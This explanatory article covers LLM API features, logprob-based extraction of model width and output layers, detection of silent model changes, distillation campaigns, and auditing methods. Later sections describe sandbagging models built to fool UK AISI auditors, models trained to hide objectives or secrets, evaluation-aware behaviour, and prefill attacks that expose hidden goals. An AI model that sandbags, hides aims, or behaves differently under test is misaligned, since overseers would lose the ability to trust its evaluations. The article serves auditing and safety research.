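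The server queues the user's message while it finishes the current output item (a stretch of reasoning, a message or a tool call) and any tool work already running on OpenAI's servers. It then starts a new response that includes the user's message. It doesn't rewrite text it has already sent, undo earlier actions or cancel tools that have started. If the model is waiting for a tool result or an approval, the user's message stays in the queue.

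Steering is most useful in long tasks with many items. If the model is writing its final message, the server finishes that message first, so steering has much the same effect as an ordinary next turn. If the model is partway through a long stretch of reasoning based on a mistaken assumption, it finishes that stretch before it receives the correction.

The steering interface doesn't show when the model is uncertain. GPT-6 Astra returns no logprobs, so users have to judge from the visible output or from what they know about the task. GPT-6 Sol and Luna appear to return logprobs with reasoning off, and a program could in principle monitor them for signs of uncertainty. Any message the program sent would still have to wait until the current item was complete.

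### Letting the model ask

Tool calls are the closest thing to a pause on closed models. A developer can define a tool called "ask_user" and describe when the model should use it. If the model calls the tool, the response stops, and the application shows the user the question and sends back the answer as the tool's result. According to Anthropic, Claude then continues the same response. The application must also return the thinking blocks unchanged so that the model keeps the reasoning that led to the question.

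The model decides when to pause and ask the user a question, and the caller has limited control over this. Callers can't force a tool call on six recent Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Where forcing is possible, the response begins with the tool call, with no reasoning before it, so the question can't come from a doubt that came up in earlier reasoning within that response.

A model can also end its turn with a clarifying question. This works on any chat interface, but models don't reliably ask one when it is needed. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fan and colleagues in which reasoning models received questions with missing information. The models wrote two to four times as many tokens instead of pointing out the gap. Text suggesting that information was missing often appeared early in their reasoning, which then became repetitive. A pause controlled by outside software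 is meant for this situation.

An application can partly replace the missing signal by sampling several answers and asking the user a question if the answers disagree. Five samples from Claude Fable 5.2 would cost about 22 cents at 500 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens each. This method shows that the answer is uncertain but not where the uncertainty arose.

With closed models, a person can therefore supply information between complete pieces of output, but can't change the reasoning itself or stop it at an uncertain token.

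| Method | Where new text can enter | What or who decides the moment | Available on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting reasoning | After any token | The caller | Self-hosted models |
| Stopping on high entropy | After any token | A threshold set by the caller | Self-hosted models |
| Mid-turn steering | After the current output item | The user, without an uncertainty signal | GPT-6 family |
| Question through a tool | At a tool call | The model | Models that can call tools |
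| Clarifying question in the reply | In the next turn | The model | Any chat model |
| Question after samples disagree | In the next turn | A threshold set by the caller | Any chat model |

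## What log-probabilities reveal about the model itself, and why providers withhold them

Providers limit insertion and branching partly because competitors can use them to copy a model. Logprobs raise a similar concern because enough of them can reveal facts about the model, including its size and number format. Customers can use the same information to check whether a provider has changed a model without announcing it or replaced it with a cheaper one.

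### How probabilities disclose a model's width

The network computes a list of d numbers for the context, where d is the model's hidden width. The output layer, the last set of weights in the network, holds a list of the same length for each token. The network gets a token's logit by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

Suppose the model in the soup example has a width of 2. The table shows its stored lists and the logits they give in three contexts.

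| Token | Stored list | Logit in context A (2, 1) | Logit in context B (1, 3) | Logit in context C (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| cold | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| ready | (1, −2) | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| gone | (−1, 1) | −1 | 2 | −4 |

The logits in context A are those of the original example. An outsider who sees only the logits can work out that each logit in context C is twice the one in A minus the one in B. For "ready", that is 2 × 0 − (−5) = 5. The logits in any other context would also be a mixture of those in A and B, because two numbers per context allow only two independent kinds of variation. Four logits could vary in four independent ways, so an outsider who finds only two can infer that d = 2.

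In general, let W be the output layer, with one row per token, and h the list for the context. The logits are then

z = Wh

At most d of the resulting vectors are independent, no matter how many contexts an outsider collects, so all the vectors lie in a d-dimensional subspace. An API that returns logprobs instead of logits shifts each vector by an unknown constant, but subtracting the vector's average removes it. Rounding errors add a little spurious variation, so researchers calculate how much each independent direction contributes to the variation and look for the point where the contributions drop almost to zero.

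The collected vectors also reveal the output layer's weight matrix W, except for the choice of coordinates. The logits are Wh, where h is the hidden vector for a context, so doubling W and halving every h leaves them unchanged. So does replacing W with WG and every h with G⁻¹h, for any invertible d × d matrix G. An outsider can therefore recover WG but can't tell what G is.

### What researchers extracted in 2024

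Two research groups independently applied this idea to commercial models in 2024. These models have widths in the thousands and vocabularies of perhaps 100,000 tokens, so the groups needed thousands of complete distributions. OpenAI's API returned only the five most probable tokens, but it let callers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. A large bias could lift any token into the list, and subtracting the bias gave the token's original logit relative to the top token's.

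Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tested five OpenAI models with the company's permission.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
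| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. On open models, whose widths are public, the method's answer was almost always within one or two of the correct width. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a nominal width of 768. The method found 757, and the researchers showed that the model uses only 757 independent directions.

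Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) published an estimate of GPT-3.5's width in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 distributions from gpt-3.5-turbo for less than $1,000 and found that the contributions of successive directions dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. Because widths are usually powers of two and corrupted outputs can only raise the count, they guessed a true width of 4,096. Most known models of that width have about 7 billion parameters. Inferring a similar size for GPT-3.5 is much less certain than the measurement, because a model that activates only some of its parameters for each token could be far larger.

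The leak was surprising, but it exposed only a small part of the model. For example, an output layer with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 410 million weights, or about 6% of a 7-billion-parameter model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method to earlier layers and no immediate practical consequence of learning the output layer.

OpenAI and Google nevertheless changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. The researchers had suggested several defences, including preventing callers from using token biases and logprobs in the same request. This may explain the March 2024 forum report that OpenAI's biases had stopped affecting the returned logprobs.

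### What narrower interfaces still disclose

Callers can still recover logits from an API that withholds logprobs if it lets them set token biases. They can raise a token's bias until the server picks it, and the bias needed shows how far the token's logit was below the top one. Carlini and colleagues needed about 3.7 requests per logit this way, compared with one request for every four logits when the API returned logprobs. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026) recovered exact logits from the chosen tokens alone. Its method succeeded in 504 of 704 tests on small open models, including every test where the values were within the method's range.

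Removing token biases is more effective, but even one logprob per token reveals something about the model. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) assumed an API that allows no biases and returns only the logprob of the drawn token. They used strange prompts, such as mixtures of emoji and Braille, after which almost any token could come next. They sampled each prompt many times to collect logprobs for the same large set of tokens after every prompt.

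Ellis and colleagues' estimates of the width of 32 open models were off by 23% on average and exactly right for four. Their method typically took about 400 billion tokens, 12 to 190 times as many as the method of Carlini and colleagues would use. At $1 per million tokens, that would cost $400,000. Ellis and colleagues also estimated the number of layers and parameters from how long a model took to respond to long prompts. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, these estimates were off by about 50% on average, even given the correct width. A provider can't easily hide response times, so withholding logprobs doesn't keep a model's size entirely secret.

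A single list of logprobs can reveal the number format of the logits. BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI, can represent only multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32. Converting logits to logprobs hides this grid by subtracting the softmax constant, but the constant is the same for every token at a position. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, ICLR 2026) describes a search for a constant that puts all 20 values back on a grid.

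Twenty values are enough because a false match is unlikely. FP16, another 16-bit format, has steps eight times finer than BF16's. If the logits were in FP16, each would have about a 1 in 8 chance of landing on the BF16 grid. Once the first value has fixed the constant, the chance that the other 19 all fit is about 1 in 10^17.

Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16. This supports the explanation that rounding produced the steps of 0.125 that led one forum user to accuse OpenAI of tampering. The logprobs in the headline example from OpenAI's recipe, −0.028 and −4.278, also differ by a whole number of these steps (4.25, or 34 steps). A customer could use the method to notice a switch to cheaper, less precise arithmetic, though the format of the logits doesn't prove which format the rest of the model uses.

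### Why identical requests return different numbers

A customer can't detect a change by repeating a request and checking whether the logprobs match, because they rarely match exactly even when the model hasn't changed. Computers round after each step, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

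A server processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order of its calculations, which can slightly change the logprobs. Successive requests may also go to different machines. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found small differences in logprobs between two types of Nvidia chip and between versions of the same software. With the temperature set so that the server always picked the top token, none of 100 answers from commercial hosts exactly matched the answer from their own copy of the model.

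Such differences can be large. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) compared two standard ways of computing attention, the operation that lets a network relate tokens to one another. In 32-bit arithmetic, every logit agreed to within 0.0001. In BF16, the largest difference on each prompt averaged 2.08, and the top token changed on 8% of prompts. Compressing a model's weights to 8 bits changed its logits by at most about 1. A harmless software update can therefore shift logits more than compressing the model to save money.

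### Detecting that a model has changed

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, treat each returned logprob as a noisy measurement and compare averages. Their test has four steps:

1. Send the prompt "x" several times in each of two periods, and request one output token with its top-k list.
2. Average each token's logprob within each period. If a token is missing from a list, use the lowest value on that list.
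3. Calculate the average difference between the two periods.
4. Shuffle all the responses into two random groups many times, and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one.

If a(i) and b(i) are the averages for token i in the two periods, and n tokens appeared, the difference is

S = (1/n) Σ |a(i) − b(i)|

Suppose the averages for "hot", "cold", "ready" and "gone" move from −0.44, −1.44, −2.44 and −3.44 to −0.50, −1.30, −2.40 and −3.60. S is then (0.06 + 0.14 + 0.04 + 0.16)/4, or 0.10. If only 1% of random shuffles give a difference that large, noise is an unlikely explanation.

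A single token is enough to detect a change because most changes to a model affect nearly all its weights, and therefore its response to any prompt. Chauvin and colleagues tested this on 290 altered versions of five open models. The smallest change they could detect was one step of fine-tuning on a single conversation. They could also detect the removal of one weight in 1,024. A test based on exam questions detected removal only when it reached one weight in 16, and a test that compares sampled texts only when it reached one in two.

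| Method | AUROC over all changes | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprobs of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of sampled texts | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices. The difference in AUROC between logprobs and algebra questions is within the margin of error, so the clearest advantages of logprobs are lower cost and sensitivity to very small changes. All three methods performed poorly on LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less than ordinary fine-tuning does. In one model, a step of LoRA moved them about 3,000 times less.

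The researchers then monitored 189 commercial endpoints (each a particular model at a particular provider) for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, 34 of them to open-weight models. The host of an open-weight model can change the software, compress the weights or add a hidden prompt, though customers may assume that the model stays the same because its weights are public. In one case, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because the provider had changed the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

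No provider confirmed a specific change. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The researchers found no changes at 19 OpenAI endpoints, but they had set a high threshold to avoid false alarms, so they may have missed smaller changes.

The test can't distinguish a new model from new software. The full distributions that researchers could collect in 2024 let them tell more precisely what had changed. In the soup example, the stored lists make the logit of "gone" always equal that of "cold" minus that of "hot". If the probabilities change but this relationship holds, the output layer is the same, and Finlayson and colleagues would suspect a new hidden prompt or retraining of only the earlier layers. If the relationship changes too, the provider has probably retrained the whole model or replaced it.

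A provider that knows the test prompt could also easily evade monitoring by sending every request that consists of "x" to the old model and everything else to the new one. *Trust from afar*, a 2026 study of GPT-2, found that the choice of test prompts mattered more than the type of modification. One deceptive system passed tests made of repeated tokens but failed the first mixed test. An auditor should therefore vary the prompts, which costs more but still far less than the rival methods.

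### Checking which model an API serves

Log-probabilities can help a customer check whether an API serves the advertised model, or help a developer check whether someone else's product is a modified copy of its own model. They can show where a model came from even after fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned model still assigns high probability to many of the same tokens as the original.

In *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?* (ICML 2026), Kim and Lee tested this on 182 model variants in six families. They assumed an auditor who can't choose the prompts and sees only one logprob per token. A score based on the likelihood of whole sequences separated descendants of a known model from unrelated members of the same family with an AUROC between 0.85 and 1.00.

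That is good enough for screening but not for an accusation. Suppose a test flags 90% of descendants and 10% of other models, and 5% of the models an auditor checks are descendants. Only about a third of the flagged models would be descendants. Kim and Lee also found that the score couldn't identify which derivative an API was serving or reconstruct a family tree, and that a hostile system prompt could defeat it. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tries to reconstruct the family tree, but its method requires scoring access.

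The likelihood score requires logprobs, but other tests of whether one model was derived from another need only text. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether two models' outputs are more similar than those of unrelated models. On more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, 90–95% of the models the test flagged were real derivatives, and it found 80–90% of all the derivatives. The auditor must be able to choose the prompts, which Kim and Lee did not assume.

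*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes how a developer can test whether a suspected model descends from its own. The developer privately knows the order of its training data and checks whether the suspected model's probabilities, or matching phrases in its text, correlate with that order. A correlation would be hard to explain if the suspected model had a different origin. The test worked even when the researchers estimated probabilities from text responses, but it couldn't identify the source of short texts such as social media posts.

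Text alone is also enough to catch many resellers that charge for an expensive model but serve a cheap one. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about numerical facts so obscure that the official model can only just recall them, or gives the same wrong answer each time. For example, a model might always give the same incorrect height for a little-known mountain, and a different model is unlikely to repeat that error.

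The auditor first measures how often the official model disagrees with its own earlier answers, then tests whether the reseller disagrees more often. If the official model's rate is at most 10%, a reseller serving that model would produce 20 or more disagreements in 100 answers by chance about once in 500 audits.

In tests on 16 commercial endpoints, the method detected all 155 substitutions by a cheaper or similarly priced model and raised no false alarms. An audit of GPT-6 Astra, which returns no logprobs, cost about $0.67 after the initial setup. Seven of 28 reseller endpoints gave answers inconsistent with the official model. The method raised no false alarms in 46 control tests across two experiments, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%, so one or two of the seven could be mistakes.

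Fang and colleagues designed the test to ignore small differences in how companies run the same model, so it can't replace the logprob test for detecting subtle changes. Other text-only tests have similar limits. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the outputs of four models from those of compressed versions, but the classifiers were only about 50% accurate, no better than guessing. Compressing Llama 3 70B lowered its score on a broad exam only from 78.2% to 77.8%.

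An honest provider can also fail a text test. According to *AgentProv* (2026), a hidden system prompt can distort a model's writing so much that the model looks like a different one. Logprob tests have the same weakness, because a hidden prompt also changes the probabilities.

An auditor needs trusted values for comparison to verify a model by its logprobs. The auditor can compute these independently for an open-weight model but has to get them from the provider for a closed one. Logprobs can therefore show that a closed model has changed since last month, but not that it was the advertised model to begin with. Cai and colleagues suggest that servers could instead use chips that certify which software and weights are running, though the provider would have to agree to this. In their test with many simultaneous requests, using these chips reduced the server's output by about 3%.

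### The reasons providers give

Providers have explained why they hide reasoning but have published little about why they withhold logprobs. Anthropic says that people who edited a conversation could get Claude to decrypt and print its hidden reasoning, which they could then use to train another model (distillation). OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes an operation that got models to reproduce their protected reasoning without breaking the encryption.

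The clearest known case of providers limiting logprobs for a stated purpose is their response to the extraction of output layers in 2024. Google later confirmed that it had deliberately stopped returning logprobs, but gave no reason.

Outsiders have to infer providers' other motives. The server already has to score every token before sampling one, and a list of 20 log-probabilities is tiny compared with a full distribution, so saving money is a possible motive but seems a weak one.

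Protecting hidden text is a more plausible reason to withhold logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues cite a 2023 method by Morris and colleagues that reconstructs a prompt from the probabilities of what follows it. If this also worked for reasoning tokens, the logprobs of a visible answer could leak part of the reasoning. OpenAI lets callers request logprobs only with reasoning off, which would prevent that. Another possible explanation for this rule is that an answer's logprobs are a poor measure of uncertainty once the model has reasoned its way to that answer.

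### Does the distillation argument justify withholding logprobs?

The argument for withholding logprobs to prevent distillation has four premises:

1. Logprobs help competitors copy a model.
2. Copying does harm.
3. Withholding logprobs makes copying harder.
4. The resulting loss to users is smaller than the harm prevented.

In principle, logprobs make copying a model more efficient. A copier who sees only the word "hot" learns that it was a possible next token, and would need about 2,200 samples to estimate its 64% probability to within two percentage points. A single list of logprobs gives that probability and those of the main alternatives.

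Someone copying a model doesn't need exact probabilities at each position, because training on many different texts also teaches the copy which words are likely. If the copy and the original have different vocabularies, the copier can't use the probabilities directly. Logprobs for the answer also leave out the reasoning, which recent campaigns have tried to extract.

The best evidence on the value of text alone comes from Anthropic, which has never returned logprobs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accuses three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Competitors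 evidently found text valuable enough to collect on this scale, though logprobs might have reduced the number of exchanges they needed.

Anthropic argues that copying models is harmful because the copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so they could help people develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It also says that copying undermines US export controls on advanced chips. In September 2026, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) published an advisory stating that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models, and that this had greatly shortened their development times and reduced their costs.

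Copying clearly harms the original developers commercially. The harm to the public is harder to assess, because copying also gives customers cheaper models, and neither document's central claims include a measure of how much more dangerous the copies are. Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method when a company applies it to its own models. The safety argument is strongest for models that could seriously help with weapons or cyberattacks, and weak for the leak of a model's width, which gives a competitor no new capability.

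There is good evidence that protecting a model's reasoning makes the model harder to copy. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that new defences reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90–99%. The Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), specifies that this figure refers to reasoning tokens. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

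No comparable figures exist for logprobs. Claude returned none before or after its new defences, so the improvement must have come from other measures. A copier without logprobs can still collect or buy answers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes buying other people's conversations with a model as hard to block. Withholding logprobs therefore probably makes copying somewhat less efficient, but it does not block the main method, which is to use the model's answers.

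When providers withhold logprobs, users lose a cheap way to measure uncertainty in short answers, the most sensitive test for unannounced model changes, and a way to screen for copied models. Providers can lose too, since a developer that suspects a rival of copying its model could use the rival's logprobs as evidence. Tests that use only the model's text output can do some of these jobs, especially detecting dishonest resellers, but they can't detect very small changes to a model.

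Finlayson and colleagues argue that the benefits of the leak outweigh its harms. Customers who can detect changes have more reason to trust a provider, and a competitor who learns a model's width can't use it to rebuild the model or improve its own. This argument is convincing for leaked architectural details but less so for distillation, which they treat as an existing threat that their methods only make more efficient. They wrote in 2024, before Anthropic and the US agencies published evidence of industrial-scale copying.

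### Narrower remedies

Providers have options between returning everything and returning nothing.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What users keep |
|---|---|---|
| Replace token biases with a list of banned tokens | The cheap extraction methods of 2024 | Logprobs and the ability to block words |
| Allow biases or logprobs in a request, but not both | The cheapest methods; extraction from biases alone remains possible | Both features, used separately |
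| Add a little random noise to logprobs | Identification of the number format | Uncertainty estimates and, with averaging, change detection |
| Return one logprob per token, without alternatives | Direct access to most of the distribution | Average logprobs and screening for descent |
| Limit the number of requests for logprobs | Large-scale collection from a single account | Hourly monitoring |

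Carlini and colleagues proposed the first three, though they warned that adding enough noise to protect the output layer could make logprobs less useful. Much less noise would hide the number format. An error of 0.01 in a logprob changes the probability by about 1%, but it would hide the small steps between values in a 16-bit format. The same noise would hardly hinder distillation, because someone copying the model could still learn from probabilities that are 1% off.

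Kim and Lee recommend one logprob per token as a minimum standard of transparency. Ellis and colleagues show that this standard would still let someone roughly estimate the model's width, but at a cost that would deter most people. A copier would also learn much less from it than from a top-20 list. For "hot", the copier would learn the probability of 64% but not how the other 36% was divided among other tokens.

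Providers could limit how many logprobs each account can request, because monitoring a model requires far fewer than copying it. Hourly monitoring uses 24 output tokens a day. If each account could request logprobs for only 100 tokens a day, a network of 24,000 fraudulent accounts could collect 2.4 million a day, enough for 2,400 answers of 1,000 tokens each. At that rate, collecting logprobs for 16 million such answers would take about 18 years. The limit would rule out everyday use of logprobs to estimate uncertainty, but customers could still check whether the model they are paying for has changed.

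## What an outside auditor can conclude at each level of access

A customer who monitors logprobs only wants to know whether a model has changed. Auditors ask harder questions, such as whether a model is biased or hides what it can do. Seeing a model write instructions for making a poison once is enough to establish that it can, but a thousand refusals don't rule out that it will comply with the next request. Repeated sampling lets auditors put an upper bound on how often a behaviour occurs after the prompts they sampled, but not after prompts nobody has tried.

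Suppose a developer has trained a model to misbehave whenever the prompt contains one particular sequence of three tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^15 such sequences. An auditor who tested a million of them every second would need about 32 years to try them all.

Better access helps auditors find bad outputs faster and can provide some evidence about behaviour they haven't observed. But it can also make bad outputs harder to interpret. If harmful text appears only after an auditor has written the start of the reply or retrained the model, it shows what someone could make the model do, which may differ from what ordinary users will see.

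### Four audit questions

| Question | Text only | Top-k list | Scoring access | Prefill | Weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model show a given bias? | Count verdicts on matched cases | Measure small shifts in a one-word verdict | Compare the probability of the same written assessment in both cases | Get a verdict before any justification | Test whether removing the model's internal representation of a trait changes the verdict |
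| Does it pursue a hidden aim? | Look for the aim in ordinary behaviour | See likely words that the model did not choose | Compare suspected aims that the auditor can already name | Get past a trained refusal to discuss the aim | Search the activations for related concepts |
| Does its written reasoning drive its answers? | See whether a hint changes the answer | Learn little, because the reasoning has usually settled the answer | Measure the answer's probability after edited reasoning | Let the model continue from edited reasoning | Test whether the answer is already detectable before the reasoning starts |
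| Does it behave differently when it suspects a test? | Compare test-like prompts with realistic ones | Measure small shifts in short answers | Measure how probable the model finds "This is a test" | Have it complete a sentence about its situation | Look for signs of deception, or fine-tune the model to bring out hidden abilities |

Bias is a difference in rates, so a single reply can't prove it. Suppose a model recommends an interview with probability 0.90 when a résumé has a man's name and 0.88 when the same résumé has a woman's. Detecting that gap reliably by counting verdicts takes about 3,800 replies for each name. If the verdict is one token and the API returns logprobs, a few requests are enough. But almost any change of name will shift the logprobs a little, so the auditor needs many names and résumés to show that the shift depends on gender. If the model reasons before giving its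 verdict, the bias may enter during the reasoning, and the auditor has to count verdicts again.

Scoring is less useful for hidden aims, because the auditor has to think of the aim before scoring a sentence about it. With prefill, the auditor can start the reply with "My secret goal is" and let the model finish, without guessing the aim first. Any fluent model will complete that sentence, even one with no secret goal, so the auditor should try the same prefill on a similar model that has no reason to hold the suspected aim.

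An auditor with text-only access can add a hint to the prompt, then check whether the answer changes and whether the summary of the reasoning mentions the hint. If the summary omits the hint, the auditor can't tell whether the model's reasoning also omitted it. The auditor also can't resample or edit the written reasoning.

Behaving differently in tests is the most serious of the four problems, because it casts doubt on every other result. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, classifies detecting an evaluation and underperforming on it as a form of deception. An auditor can compare the model's responses to prompts that look like tests and prompts that look like everyday use, but has to guess which features the model reacts to. The provider could also treat the auditor's account differently, so an audit should include a check that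 customers get the same model.

### The argument that black-box access is insufficient

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al.) is the best-known case for deeper access. It concludes that white-box access allows substantially more scrutiny than black-box access, as does "outside-the-box" access to documentation, training data and internal test results. It also quotes Google's opposing view, written in 2021 while the company was lobbying on the EU's AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as input/output audits.

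Casper and colleagues start their argument from the number of possible inputs. Auditors who can only send queries have to guess which prompts matter, and a developer who knows the test can correct the model's behaviour on those prompts alone. With the weights, an auditor can calculate gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the output, and use them to search for failures. This works very well for images. Text is harder because a token can't be changed slightly, and they accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive. Attacks that researchers developed on open models also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2. The remaining advantage of having the weights is variety, since gradient searches find nonsense strings that a person would be very unlikely to try.

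Weights might also provide evidence that a failure is absent, which queries can't do. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may pander to its users' politics. Black-box tests can only add more examples in which it didn't pander. It would be stronger evidence if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal. But a capable model almost certainly keeps track of what a user has said, so a classifier will usually succeed, which shows only that the model could pander. If a classifier doesn't succeed, it may just be a poor classifier. Casper and colleagues describe thorough analysis of large networks as an open challenge. For now, their example supports letting auditors develop such methods more than it supports trusting the results.

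Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model normally doesn't show, because a few examples are often enough to undo safety training. Such a finding matters more if others could also retrain the model, as anyone can when the weights are open. If the model is closed and its weights stay secure, the finding is weaker evidence of danger to the public, but it can still show that the model was hiding an ability during tests.

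Auditors may also have to explain a model's decisions, but Casper and colleagues point out that a model's own explanations often don't match its actual reasoning. The models that left Einstein off a list and then gave an unrelated reason are an example. This supports giving auditors more than a model's text output, but not necessarily the weights. The researchers who found the mismatch only inserted text into the models' reasoning, which an API could allow.

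The case for sharing information about development is the hardest to rebut. Researchers found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked in widely used training datasets by searching the data, and nobody could have established that it was there by querying a model. Auditors can also use information about methods to decide what to test. For example, if a company collected its training ratings from an unrepresentative group of people, an auditor can test for that group's biases.

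### Auditing games

Researchers can test these claims in an auditing game, in which one team gives a model a secret flaw and another team tries to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit weaknesses in the process that scored its answers during training, and to conceal that aim. *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, reports that three of four teams found the hidden aim. The team that failed had only API access, while the other three had the model's weights and training data.

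This result fits the argument for deeper access, but the experiment was small. If one of four equally skilled teams was going to fail regardless of access, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the API team. The successful teams also had both the weights and the data, so we can't tell from this result which of them mattered. Searching the training documents alone might have been enough.

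In a later game, auditors had the weights but no training data. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team at UK AISI five models, two of which were sandbagging, or deliberately performing below their ability. The team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and inspect activations, then 80 more in which it could also fine-tune the models.

| Model | True status | Verdict without fine-tuning | Verdict with fine-tuning |
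|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on most tasks | Missed | Caught |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks | Caught | Missed |
| Maple | Harmless | Accused | Cleared |
| Baobab | Harmless | Accused | Accused |
| Yew | Harmless | Accused | Accused |

The team got one model right without fine-tuning and two with it. Random guessing would have got 2.5 right on average. Before fine-tuning, the auditors were confident that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy.

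Top-k lists might not have helped with Cedar, because its makers trained a 70-billion-parameter model to copy the full probability distributions of an 8-billion-parameter one, except after a secret password. Its logprobs would therefore have looked much like those of a weaker model performing at full ability. Oak shows the problem of untested prompts. It underperformed when its tool description used the usual four-space indentation and showed its full ability when the indentation was two spaces.

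Fine-tuning was the most effective method. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct answer to a task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. This training sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was holding back. Fine-tuning is therefore better as a precaution than as a test, because a developer can train away possible sandbagging without first proving that it exists.

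The auditors with weights and data mostly succeeded, and those with weights alone did badly. This suggests that the training data explains much of the success in the first game, but the comparison is imperfect because the makers of the sandbagging models were trying to mislead the auditors. They gave some of the harmless models odd habits, such as using double negatives, to attract suspicion. Neither game ran a proper test, which would give some teams a model's data without its weights and other teams the same model's weights without its data.

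### Prefill compared with interpretability tools

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for uncovering secrets in three kinds of model, each trained to use a secret and deny knowing it. One gave hints about a secret word, one followed a coded instruction, and one knew whether the user was a man or a woman. A smaller language model, acting as the auditor, tried to guess the secret.

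Prefills such as "My secret is:" raised the auditor's success above 90% for the coded instruction and the user's gender. Having the model write the user's next message did the same, perhaps because it had learned to keep secrets only when writing its own messages. The gender result is less impressive because a random guess would be right half the time. Almost nothing worked well on the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that token. Asking for the word in another language helped.

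Tools that read activations usually improved the guesses too, but by less. A model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its activations at that moment may contain no trace of it. The way researchers build a test model can also make these tools look unrealistically effective. This happened in an earlier version of the experiment, when Cywiński and colleagues trained two of the three kinds of model without mixing in unrelated conversations. The activations were then biased towards the secret all the time.

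Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, giving each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. This produced 56 models. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

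| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefill, plain continuation or writing the user's turn, with the agent choosing each prompt | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefill, with another model generating many prompts | 51.6% |
| Writing the user's turn, with another model generating many prompts | 53.2% |
| Plain continuation, with another model generating many prompts | 58.0% |
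| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The same kind of access was worthless or very useful, depending on the software around it. When the agent was left to use plain continuation on its own, it never tried to in two thirds of the runs. When the agent had prefill, it often chose openings the model would probably have written anyway.

White-box tools raised the average success rate on the easiest models from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. On the models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered success by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points. Changing activations to increase honesty was harmful overall because the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent then investigated those faults.

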